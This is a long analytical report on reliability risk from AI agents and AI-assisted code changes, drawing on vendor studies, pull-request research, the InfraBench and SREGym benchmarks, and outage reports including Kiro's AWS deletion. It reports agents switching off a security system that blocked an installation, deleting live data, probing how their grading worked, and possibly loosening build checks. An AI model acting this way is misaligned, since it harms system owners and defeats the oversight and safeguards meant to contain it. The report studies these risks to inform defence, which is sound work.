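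Conventional automation is a much weaker precedent for the chance that an agent's change will fail, because it is more repeatable than an agent. Google's program would presumably have misread an empty response every time, so one test with an empty response would have exposed the bug, and one correction would have removed it. Race conditions are a partial exception, since they depend on timing and can stay hidden for years. But an agent can choose different commands for the same task even under the same conditions. If it chose a harmful one in 1 run out of 200, a team that tested it 50 times would have about a 78% chance of seeing no problem, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful choice at least once.

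Conventional automation also cannot switch to a method it wasn't programmed to use. The Enactors could apply and delete plans, but they could not have granted themselves new permissions, however badly their timing went wrong. An engineer can read such a program and list everything it can do. When one of Google's repair scripts failed several times, the automation stopped and notified a person, whereas an agent whose usual method fails may look for another. A script written to fix a minor bug would be very unlikely to delete a whole environment, as Kiro did at Amazon.

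Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares on-call agents to automated control systems but also points out this difference. His example is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that people would not have. He expects agents to make some outages worse before anyone steps in.

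The same flexibility could prevent outages. A program with no sanity check will erase every machine if its filter is empty, but an agent might notice that a request to close one site should not affect machines worldwide. Human operators are a closer precedent for agents than earlier automation is, since they also use judgement and improvise. Even so, Hochstein argues that people know how to predict their colleagues' behaviour but cannot yet predict an agent's. Everyone would find it unreasonable for a colleague to break through the company's security to finish a task, and few teams plan for it.

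Unless a task requires a fixed sequence of steps, Bainbridge recommends catching human error by checking the effects of an operator's actions, because such a check assumes nothing about the operator's strategy. This advice therefore suits agents better than it suits conventional automation. For example, a limit on how many disks anyone can erase in an hour would apply whichever commands an agent chose.

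## Failure rates in organisations that make more changes with AI

The outage collections could not give a risk per change because they did not include the number of changes. Some companies that sell tools to software teams can count both changes and failures, because their products record pull requests, test results, releases and incidents at many customers. Several have published what happened to these numbers as their customers' engineers adopted AI. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people working with an AI tool, so it shows what happens to failures when AI speeds people up, and only indirectly what would happen if agents changed live systems themselves.

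All of these publishers have a commercial interest in the subject. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and Faros sells software that tracks engineering work and sets rules for AI tools. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* covers more than 500 organisations from April to June 2026, all of them clients of his employer, DX, which sells a platform for measuring developers' productivity. CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, and reports on millions of those tests. DORA, whose 2025 report is based on a survey of about 5,000 people, belongs to Google, which sells cloud services and AI models. These interests may affect which numbers the publishers headline, though they don't make the data wrong.

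### Faros's tripled incident rate

The most alarming figure comes from Faros, which compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use and found that incidents per merged pull request rose by 242.7%. Faros calculated this from its own records, not from DORA's report, which it also discusses at length.

The 242.7% rise in incidents per merged pull request does not fit well with two other figures in the same report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36). For the ratio to rise by 242.7%, the number of merged pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. Since each developer merged more of them, the teams would have had to lose about 60% of their developers.

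The bug figures are roughly consistent under the same check. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, which implies a rise of about 33% in bugs per pull request, close to the 28.7% Faros reports. So the problem seems to lie with the incident figures rather than the whole dataset.

The most likely explanation is that the incident figures come from different sets of teams. Faros published a measure if at least six companies supplied data for it, but did not say how many companies were behind each incident figure. The 242.7% figure could therefore be based on far fewer than 22,000 developers. Results vary a lot between samples. In Faros's 2025 report, which used a different sample, merged pull requests per developer rose by 98%.

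Averaging could also produce the gap, even if every figure came from the same teams. Suppose two teams each start with 10 incidents and 1,000 pull requests. The first team later has 10 incidents again but merges only 200 pull requests, so its ratio of incidents to pull requests rises by 400%. The second has 20 incidents and merges 2,000 pull requests, so its ratio does not change. On average, the teams' incidents rise by 50%, their pull requests by 10% and their ratios by 200%. Counted together, the teams go from 20 incidents in 2,000 pull requests to 30 in 2,200, so their combined ratio rises by only 36%. Faros does not explain how it combined its teams' figures, so this remains a guess.

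The choice of denominator matters too. Faros found that the average pull request had grown by 51.3%, counted in lines added or removed. Among the roughly 10% of its dataset that records deployments, these fell by 11.7% a week. Dividing the rise in monthly incidents by each quantity in turn gives very different results, assuming steady headcount and comparable teams:

| Incidents divided by | Change in that quantity | Implied change in the rate |
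|---|---|---|
| merged pull requests | +16% | +36% |
| deployments | −12% | +79% |
| lines of code changed | +76% | −10% |

The last row suggests that a line of code might be no riskier than before, and that there are more incidents because there is more code. Faros says it has not yet examined whether the rise persists after adjusting for the size of pull requests. The answer hardly matters to customers, who experience the 57.9% increase either way, but it matters a lot to a company deciding whether to limit the size of changes or to distrust the AI that helped write them.

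Faros also publishes only relative changes, so a prediction needs a baseline rate from another source. At the financial company in *Learning from Change*, about 24 of every 1,000 changes led to a serious incident. A 36% rise would bring that to 33, and a 242.7% rise would bring it to 82. A company that used the wrong figure to plan on-call staffing would have far too many or too few people on call.

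### Did AI cause the rise?

Faros's design cannot settle this. AI use has grown steadily, so a team's quarters of lowest use will usually be its earliest. Anything else that changed over the two years, such as a growing number of customers or better recording of incidents, also affects the comparison. Faros compared data within companies, which removes fixed differences between them but not changes over time. It also left out results that were not statistically significant. With a small sample, only large effects reach significance, so the published estimates will tend to be too large.

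Even so, some increase in failures is plausible, because Faros found that code review was under strain. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and 31.3% more pull requests merged without review. If the second figure is a count, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%, because the total number of pull requests also rose. According to Faros, reviewers may find AI-written code harder to check because it is tidy and well named even when its logic is wrong. A reviewer who relies on sloppiness as a warning sign would miss such errors.

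Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the dataset. Faros counts only those that an agent wrote and submitted without a person initiating the change, so agents may have written most of the code in many others. Agents also reviewed 25% of pull requests. AI therefore mostly wrote or advised, and a person remained responsible for the change. Faros predicts that removing the person would put every measure under "an order of magnitude" more pressure, but its data contain too few such changes to support that estimate. Tests that compare agents' pull requests with people's provide better evidence.

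### Whether good engineering practice protects

DORA's 2025 survey also found that AI use was associated with less stable releases, as well as faster delivery. DORA attributes this to AI amplifying a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so teams with good tests and small changes benefit more, while those with weak practices have more problems. Faros disputes this, reporting that organisations with mature practices and high DORA scores deteriorated like the rest.

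Faros argues that surveys record how developers feel, and that developers feel productive for months before incidents accumulate. The criticism is fair for survey data on failures, since few people know their company's failure rate precisely. But DORA's respondents did report less stable releases, so they had noticed at least some of the instability. Faros's records are also imperfect, because companies define incidents differently and a company that improves its monitoring will record more of them.

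The two sides may also be measuring different kinds of protection. If a strong team's change failure rate rises from 2% to 3% and a weak team's from 10% to 15%, both have risen by half, so a study of relative increases would find no protection. Yet the strong team has 10 extra failures per 1,000 changes, while the weak team has 50. Faros standardised its measures within each company, which removes these differences in level. Its findings could therefore be correct even if a customer would be much safer with the strong team.

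If Faros identified strong organisations by their scores before AI, some will have been selected in an unusually good year, and their results would tend to get worse afterwards even if nothing had changed. The findings combine strong and weak organisations in one set of percentages, so readers cannot judge how much this matters.

The evidence does not justify dropping the ordinary safeguards or assuming that they will work at any volume of changes. A review process that works for 50 pull requests a week may fail at 150, however good the reviewers are. "Mature practice" is also too broad to test, so comparing teams with and without canary releases, before and after they adopted AI, would be more informative than comparing overall scores.

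### Failure rates that moved both ways

DX's report comes closest to measuring the change failure rate directly. Reock gives an industry benchmark of 4% and reports that rates at some companies had risen or fallen by up to 3 percentage points. He notes that the rate was already volatile before AI, but thinks AI has made the swings bigger.

With a swing of this size, a company that takes up AI and releases more changes could have far fewer failures than before, or more than twice as many. DX also found that the median number of pull requests per engineer, adjusted for complexity, rose by 37% over four quarters. Suppose a company's deployments grew by the same amount, from 1,000 a quarter to 1,370. If its failure rate stayed at 4%, its failures would rise from 40 to 55. At 7% it would have 96 failures, and at 1% it would have 14.

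Some of the swings may be due to chance. A company that deploys 100 times a quarter with a true failure rate of 4% could easily have two failures in one quarter and five in the next. Its measured rate would rise by three points even though its true rate had not changed. At 1,000 deployments a quarter, chance alone would rarely move the rate that far. Reock does not relate the swings to the number of deployments, so it is hard to know how many of them reflect real changes.

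Reock acknowledges that DX has no control group, because more than 90% of developers now use AI. Changes over time still provide some evidence, because the share of code written by AI rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026. If AI-written code caused failures three times as often as other code, that rise alone would have increased the overall failure rate by nearly 40%, for example from 4% to 5.5%, and most companies' rates should have gone up. Reock describes rates moving in both directions, which is some evidence against an effect that large, though he reports the spread of the rates rather than an average.

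Other results in the report are less encouraging. Pull requests nearly doubled in size, and recovery from failed deployments tended to take longer. Developers found code easier to understand (up 3.8%) but were less confident that they could change it without breaking something (down 6.1%). Reock hypothesises that failures in AI-written code may be harder to trace when the person who merged it never fully understood it. If he is right, repair times would rise even at companies whose failure rate had fallen.

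The vendors disagree on whether companies are releasing more often. DX found that deployments grew by double-digit percentages in most of its segments, while Faros found that deployments fell among the teams that record them. Faros's customers could be writing more code and releasing it in fewer, larger batches, which are riskier even if the code is no worse.

### CircleCI's recovery during 2026

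CircleCI's figures come from an earlier stage, before a change reaches customers. Each time a developer submits code, CircleCI runs a set of automated builds and tests called a workflow. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code for one piece of work, then merge the result into the main branch, which the team uses for releases.

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million workflows. In February, CircleCI (2026) reported that only 70.8% of workflows on main branches had succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to get a broken main branch working again, 13% longer than a year earlier. CircleCI (2026) reported that the success rate had risen to 76.7% by the second quarter, still below the mid-80% range of 2023 and 2024.

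The improvement continued in August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, summarises data on more than 22 million workflows from that month. It reports that success rates on main branches have recovered from their low and that developers are repairing broken branches sooner, even though teams run more checks per workflow. It gives no percentage for August, so the success rate may still be below its 2023 level.

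Workflow failures are different from outages, and often occur because a test caught a defect before any customer saw it. A low success rate can mean that developers submit worse code or that the tests have become stricter, and tests also fail for reasons unrelated to the change. These numbers therefore can't replace a change failure rate, but they show how quickly results can shift. Between the first and second quarters, the share of main-branch workflows that failed fell by a fifth, from 29.2% to 23.3%. Faros's analysis dates from March 2026, near the low point in CircleCI's success rate, so a forecast based on it could already be out of date.

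CircleCI cannot say for certain why the rates recovered, because better models, better tests and more cautious use of AI would all have the same effect. The pace of delivery did not recover. Since the first quarter, the number of workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40% on feature branches but by only 17% on main branches. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day. For a typical team, AI has increased the amount of unfinished work more than the number of changes that could cause an outage.

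Unfinished work can itself add risk. The newsletter illustrates this with Little's law, which states that the average time a change spends in progress equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks per change. With 40 in progress at the same pace, the average is four weeks, which gives the surrounding code twice as long to change and the developer twice as long to forget the details.

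CircleCI cites its fastest 5% of teams as proof that some have solved the problem, because its annual report shows their main-branch activity growing by 26%. Bowley notes in *More code, less delivery* that these teams' workflows lasted six seconds on average, which is too short for much building or testing. Some of the teams may be running trivial automated jobs, so this group is weak evidence for DORA's view that good practice protects teams.

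### The patching outages of November 2026

All these studies cover software that companies write for themselves. In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States drew attention to another way AI can increase the number of changes. AI tools had been finding security flaws much faster than before, and companies and agencies were hurrying to install patches to fix them.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security firm Qualys cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 newly hired contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had uncovered, according to a CNBC report cited in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

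Several large organisations had outages within six days. *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026) covers the first bank failures and Microsoft's outage. *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (IANS, 2026) gives the aviation regulator's account, and *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports on the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple.

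| Date | What failed | Official account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot | a technical issue during an upgrade |
| 13 November | US air traffic network | a flood of data, possibly from a site where a contractor was installing a router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | a software bug |
| 17 November | the NSA's classified internal network | scheduled routine maintenance |
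| 17 November | Apple's App Store and Apple Music | an internal update |

Four of the five outages came during or soon after a change, much as Google's experience would predict, but the official accounts do not mention AI-found flaws. The NSA's three-sentence statement refers only to maintenance. JPMorgan Chase called its outage an isolated incident and said it affected other banks' customers only in transactions with Chase. Microsoft said it had no indication that AI agents were responsible for its outage.

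The link to patches came from other reports. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report based on three sources. It said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI caused the outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) was more cautious. In the passages that IANS quotes, he called his assessment preliminary and said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems".

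*Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November Brian Moynihan publicly blamed the recent glitches on real-time patching against AI-related threats. His position gives the explanation weight, but it also flatters banks by presenting the outages as a side effect of diligence. Moynihan also does not run JPMorgan Chase, where the 16 November outage began.

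These accounts are mostly compatible. Installing patches is a normal part of maintenance, so the NSA's statement is consistent with what the Washington Sun's sources said. A bug at Chase could have arrived in a patch, although the bank has not said so. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the outages had different causes and that patching was creating some short-term disruption. Both can be true if each outage had its own trigger and the rush to patch contributed to several of them. The evidence points to new equipment as the cause of the air traffic network outage, and nothing published ties that outage to a security patch.

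The headlines went further. Tangermann (2026) explains that the suspected trigger was system updates, but someone who read only the title, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, would probably picture an AI system breaking a bank. According to the patching explanation, AI found the flaws, which were the reason for making so many changes at once, but people made the changes. AI need not have played any of the three roles described earlier. A count of outages caused by agents should exclude these cases, but a count of outages that AI made more likely might include them.

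Rushing can raise expected harm by increasing both the number of changes and the risk of each one. Suppose a bank installs 50 updates a month and each has a 1% chance of disrupting a service. It can expect one disruption every two months. If it has to install 200 updates a month at the same risk, it can expect two disruptions a month. If the rush also leaves less time for testing and the risk doubles, it can expect four a month, eight times the original rate.

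Security specialists describe this second effect. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it would affect. The engineer in the checkout example had the same problem with the timeout. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts the disruption as necessary for repair, and expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

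None of the statements gives the number of patches that the banks or the NSA installed, or how many of them failed, so it is impossible to tell whether each patch had become riskier or there were simply more of them. If patches had become riskier, companies need more testing before release. If the volume was the problem, they could install fewer at once and start with the most urgent. Reuters cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and some may have gone unexploited only because companies patched them quickly. But with so few flaws exploited, a bank that installs every patch within hours will often risk an outage to fix a flaw that nobody would have exploited.

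## Tests that compare agents' changes with people's

The studies of AI adoption mostly covered people working with an AI tool, so they could not compare agents' changes with people's. Public code on GitHub makes that comparison possible, because researchers can usually recognise an agent's pull request from its text. Most comparisons use a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually work with the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. The data end on 1 August 2025, so they describe agents that are more than a year old.

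The labels do not fully separate agents' changes from people's. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, points out that many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project and who may have planned or corrected the change. Some pull requests labelled as people's may also contain AI-written code that left no trace. The dataset also misses agents that work in other ways. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched commits, the saved edits that make up a project's history, and found that a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show use of Claude Code.

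### Changes that could break other code

A breaking change alters code so that other programs relying on it stop working. For example, if a developer renamed the function in the shop's stock service that checkout calls, checkout could no longer look up whether an item was in stock. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched for such changes in 4,798 pull requests by agents and 1,026 by people, all from AIDev's Python projects.

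Their program rebuilt each edited passage as it stood before and after the edit. It turned both versions into syntax trees, which represent the code's functions, classes and parameters, and compared them using 17 patterns of breaking change, such as a removed function. Two of the researchers reviewed 94 of the flagged edits. One agreed with the program's results on 95.7% of them and the other on 93.6%. Their review tested for false alarms but not for breaking changes the program missed. The program also flags a renamed function whether or not anything calls it, so the results count only potential breaking changes.

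Ferdous and colleagues found potential breaking changes in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.18% of people's. The rates per edited file show that the result depends on the task:

| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (restructuring existing code) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
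| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

A new feature is mostly new code that nothing else uses yet. Refactoring changes code that other parts of the program already rely on, so whoever does it has to know how those parts use it. An agent that has read only some of the project may not know this. That would explain why agents did worse at refactoring and chores, though the study did not test the explanation.

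The overall comparison also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. People's overall rate could reach 7.40% only if at least 86% of their edited files came from new features, the task where their rate was highest. If both groups had divided their edits evenly among the five tasks, the agents' rate would have been higher than people's, at about 5.2% against 4.7%. People's pull requests also had more chances to break something, because they averaged about 36 file edits each, against five for agents.

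Work on live systems usually means changing something that already runs, as the engineer did with the shop's timeout. For agents that operate services, the rows for refactoring and chores may therefore be a better guide than the overall figure.

### Which changes get merged

Agents' pull requests are somewhat less likely to be accepted than people's. Among merged or closed pull requests, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.80% for agents and 82.82% for people. Merge rates differ much more from one agent to another. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) counted pull requests that were still open as well, and found that projects had merged 71.48% of the 33,596 from agents.

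Merge rates are a weak measure of reliability, as a comparison with automated tests shows. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) collected the results of 99,930 automated build and test runs on the same agents' pull requests. It mainly studied changes to the configuration files that control how a project builds, tests and releases its code.

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Successful runs, build or release configuration changed | Successful runs, other changes |
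|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.59% | 64.00% | 64.12% |
| Cursor | 65.22% | 83.13% | 79.10% |
| Claude Code | 59.04% | 78.44% | 72.36% |
| Devin | 53.76% | 83.16% | 81.26% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.04% | 74.75% | 68.77% |

Codex had the highest merge rate but the lowest share of successful runs. Devin's runs succeeded most often, but projects merged only about half of its pull requests. Merge rates and run success differ partly because many rejections have nothing to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% had closed without meaningful human response and 23% duplicated other work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17%, and incorrect code for 3%.

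Across all five agents, runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the agent had changed build or release configuration and 74.87% when it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Projects merged 67.77% of the configuration changes and 71.80% of the others. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. But the study has no human comparison group, and a build can succeed because an agent loosened or removed the check that would have failed. The configuration files control how software gets built, so the result is little evidence about settings like the shop's timeout, which control software that is already running.

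### What happens after the merge

Several studies have counted merged changes that somebody soon had to fix or undo. Such changes were probably faulty, but they may not have caused outages. A release may come weeks after a merge, and many open-source projects run no live service that could have an outage.

For each merged pull request, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that edited one of the same files within 30 days. They then used a language model, which they had checked against their own judgements, to decide whether each later pull request directly fixed the earlier change. By this measure, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, an agent's merge was 1.59 times as likely to need a fix. The result rests on only 74 agents' merges and 95 of people's, so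 the true ratio could be close to 1 or well above 2.

A higher rate of fixes can also mean that a developer is doing more of everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix a bug within a week after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so there was little sign of extra repair work. To avoid counting unrelated fixes, Takerngsaksiri's team checked that each fix addressed the earlier change.

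Counts of reverts, which undo a change, give a different ranking. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 11.5% of people's merged pull requests were reverted within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' rates were close to people's. In the study of fixes, Codex had the highest rate of any agent, at 5.5%. Codex users may have preferred to patch a faulty change rather than revert it. Kraishan counted any revert that touched the pull request's most-changed file, so some of these reverts may have undone a different change.

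The evidence closest to real releases comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes between April 2025 and April 2026. Engineers reverted AI-generated C++ code about 0.9 times as often as human-written code, but the AI-generated code caused more build failures and more warnings from sanitizers, which are tools that catch errors such as misuse of memory while a program runs. The AI-generated group includes single lines that an engineer accepted from a completion tool as well as agents' edits, so the 0.9 ratio is not for agents alone.

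In all these studies, reviewers had already removed some of the faults, and they don't review agents' and people's changes equally. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers for 25.21% of those written by people and 8.08% of those written by agents. Other agents did much of the remaining reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source projects for AI research, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a formal human review, while the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

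Unequal review can create a difference between the failure rates of agents' and people's merged changes, even when both make the same number of mistakes. Suppose agents and people each submit 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. If reviewers stop 80 of the people's faulty changes and 60 of the agents', and merge everything else, then 2.2% of people's merged changes are faulty and 4.3% of agents' are, almost twice the rate. An agent with permission to change a live system directly would not go through this review, so its failure rate could be higher than any of these studies suggest.

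### How much extra volume would cancel a lower failure rate

If an agent's change is less likely to fail than a person's, a company can make more changes without having more failures. If agents take over all the changes and each is *r* times as likely to fail as a person's, the company will have as many failures as before when it makes 1/*r* times as many changes.

The figures for potential breaking changes give *r* = 11.3 ÷ 21.18 = 0.53, so failures would exceed their old level once the number of changes grew to more than about 1.9 times what it was. A team that had 20 failures in 1,000 changes a year would have about 11 if agents made the same number of changes, and 20 again if they made about 1,870. This is only an illustration, because many breaking changes never reach a live service, and a change can cause an outage without breaking any other code in this sense, as the shop's timeout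 did.

Other measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Agents' rate ÷ people's | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Potential breaking changes, per pull request | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| Potential breaking changes, refactoring only, per file | 1.54 | 0.65 times |
| Fixes within 30 days, same projects | 1.59 | 0.63 times |
| Reverts within 90 days, Codex | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| Reverts within 90 days, Devin | 1.26 | 0.79 times |
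| Reverts of AI-generated C++ at Google | about 0.9 | 1.1 times |

If the break-even volume is below 1, failures rise unless the company makes fewer changes than before. The 37% growth in pull requests that DX measured would be within a break-even volume of 1.9 but would exceed one of 1.1. To use this calculation, a company therefore needs the ratio for its own agents and tasks, which it can get by recording who or what made each change.

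The calculation also assumes that agents replace people. If people still make 1,000 changes and agents add 500, failures rise from 20 to about 25 even with the most favourable ratio. The calculation does not account for severity either. If failures caused by agents took 50% longer to repair, total downtime would start to rise at 1.25 times the old volume of changes instead of 1.9 times.

### Agents in charge of test systems

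In the pull-request studies, agents mostly wrote code for somebody else to release. In two sets of tests from 2026, agents controlled running systems, which is much closer to an agent-executed change. Human engineers didn't do the same tasks in either set, so the tests measure how well agents do but not whether people would do better.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 tasks, such as restoring power to a server by remote control, removing a crashed machine from a database cluster and installing a storage system across several machines. The agents had full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes. The study tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that lets it run commands, with three attempts at each task. Average scores, which included partial credit, ranged from 45.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 89.2% for Claude Fable 5, which completed 77.8% of its attempts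 perfectly. Newer models did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 52.6% with the same software.

Agents were better at getting a service running than at making the repair last or cleaning up afterwards. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, though these came from two tasks, and in one of them nearly every agent failed to remove a marker showing that the incident was still open. A repair that disappears at the next restart is an example of a contributing factor, since the problem can go unnoticed for months until a routine restart triggers an outage.

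Gao and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs for dangerous actions. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, and in 22 of these the agent was looking for information about how the test would be graded. The other five could have harmed a real system. Agents deleted live data from copies of a database, wiped a machine to force it back into its cluster, and switched off a security system on seven machines because one of its rules was blocking an installation. A company would care more about the risk per task than per command. The five commands came from at most five of the 515 logged attempts, or about 1%, though the review may have missed others.

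Even inspecting a system can damage it. One task required agents to recover a database from its log of recent writes. Opening the database before copying that log could make it discard the records the agent needed, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. Requiring approval for changes but not for reads would not necessarily prevent it, because opening a database looks like reading.

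*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) focuses on repairs during an outage. Its 90 problems introduce faults such as wrong settings, software bugs and failing disks on Kubernetes, a system that runs and restarts programs across many machines. An agent had to name the cause and then restore the service. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while Stratus is built for reliability work and can undo its own failed attempts.

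| Agent and model | Correct cause | Service restored | Both | Both, 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

The last column covers problems unlike those in earlier tests, such as disk faults and failures with several interacting causes. One of these problems closely resembles the shop's outage. A hotel-booking service had a timeout of 50 milliseconds and allowed up to 30 retries, and a short burst of processor load set off a retry storm that continued after the burst ended. In problems of this kind, agents usually found the bad settings, but none identified both of the interacting causes. When a disk was failing, they blamed the application and never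 examined the disk.

Each of these low scores is based on only 39 runs, so they call for some caution. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated minor faults to imitate the noise of a real system, Claude Code's score on the new kinds of failure rose from 28.2% to 48.7%, which is hard to explain except by chance. Across all 90 problems, noise lowered every agent's score for finding the cause by 2 to 11 percentage points. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible fault they saw, even after finding evidence of the real one.

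Agents also restored the service in 22% to 62% of the runs in which they named the wrong cause. Some of these repairs came on later attempts, after the agent saw that the problem persisted. In others, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy without understanding the fault. Google similarly recommends rolling back first and investigating later. But if an agent then writes the wrong cause in the incident record, the team may try to fix something that was never faulty.

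The models in *SREGym* are older than the best ones in *InfraBench*, so *SREGym*'s success rates probably understate what current agents can do. An earlier comparison, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It gave agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o four ways to manage virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud: typed commands, a web page, a programming library and a declarative tool. With a declarative tool, the user describes the system they want and the tool works out the steps.

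| Tool | Creating machines | Updating them | Monitoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed commands | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Web page | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Programming library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Declarative tool | 100% | 33% | 40% |

The success rates are out of date and come from only three to five tasks per column, but the study also shows that the choice of tool affects what an agent's change looks like. One update required deleting a machine and creating a new one. The declarative tool needed only one edited value and carried out the deletion itself, while agents using the other three tools often failed partway through. Editing one value is easier for the agent, but a reviewer could easily miss that the edit deletes a machine.

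None of these test systems served real customers, so the tests leave out some of the risk. In *SREGym*, restarts made up 29% to 40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex carried out. Restarting a program in a test cluster may do no harm if the service is healthy at the end, but on a live system it can briefly reduce capacity, as the deployment behind GitHub's outage of August 2026 did. An agent that restarts programs as freely on a live system could trigger a large outage while trying to end a smaller one.

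## Reported outages caused by AI agents, and the catalogues of agent failures

Agents have damaged live systems as well as the test systems in *InfraBench* and *SREGym*. Companies, users and reporters have described some of the live incidents in enough detail to show what went wrong. These accounts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because people don't report routine changes that succeed. Five research teams have collected failures more systematically, but four of them relied on failures that people had chosen to report.

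### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, Kiro deleted an environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. This is a clear example of an agent-executed change. The outage affected a cost tool, which Amazon identifies as AWS Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that most of the impact was in China. Customers' own programs and data were unaffected, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. If every region had the same number of Cost Explorer users, the total user downtime would equal that of a 20-minute outage in all 39 regions.

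Kiro had enough access to delete the environment. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and told reporters that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tool reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not yet require a second person to review such changes.

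Broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why it went ahead. According to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The engineer may have approved the deletion without realising how much it would remove, or somebody may have turned the requests off. Amazon's statement does not settle this. In it, Amazon also calls the event brief and does not describe the recovery. Thirteen hours is far longer than a typical rollback takes, probably because a deleted environment leaves no running copy to switch back to.

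The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports at least two AWS outages involving AI tools, including Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim of a second AWS event is entirely false.

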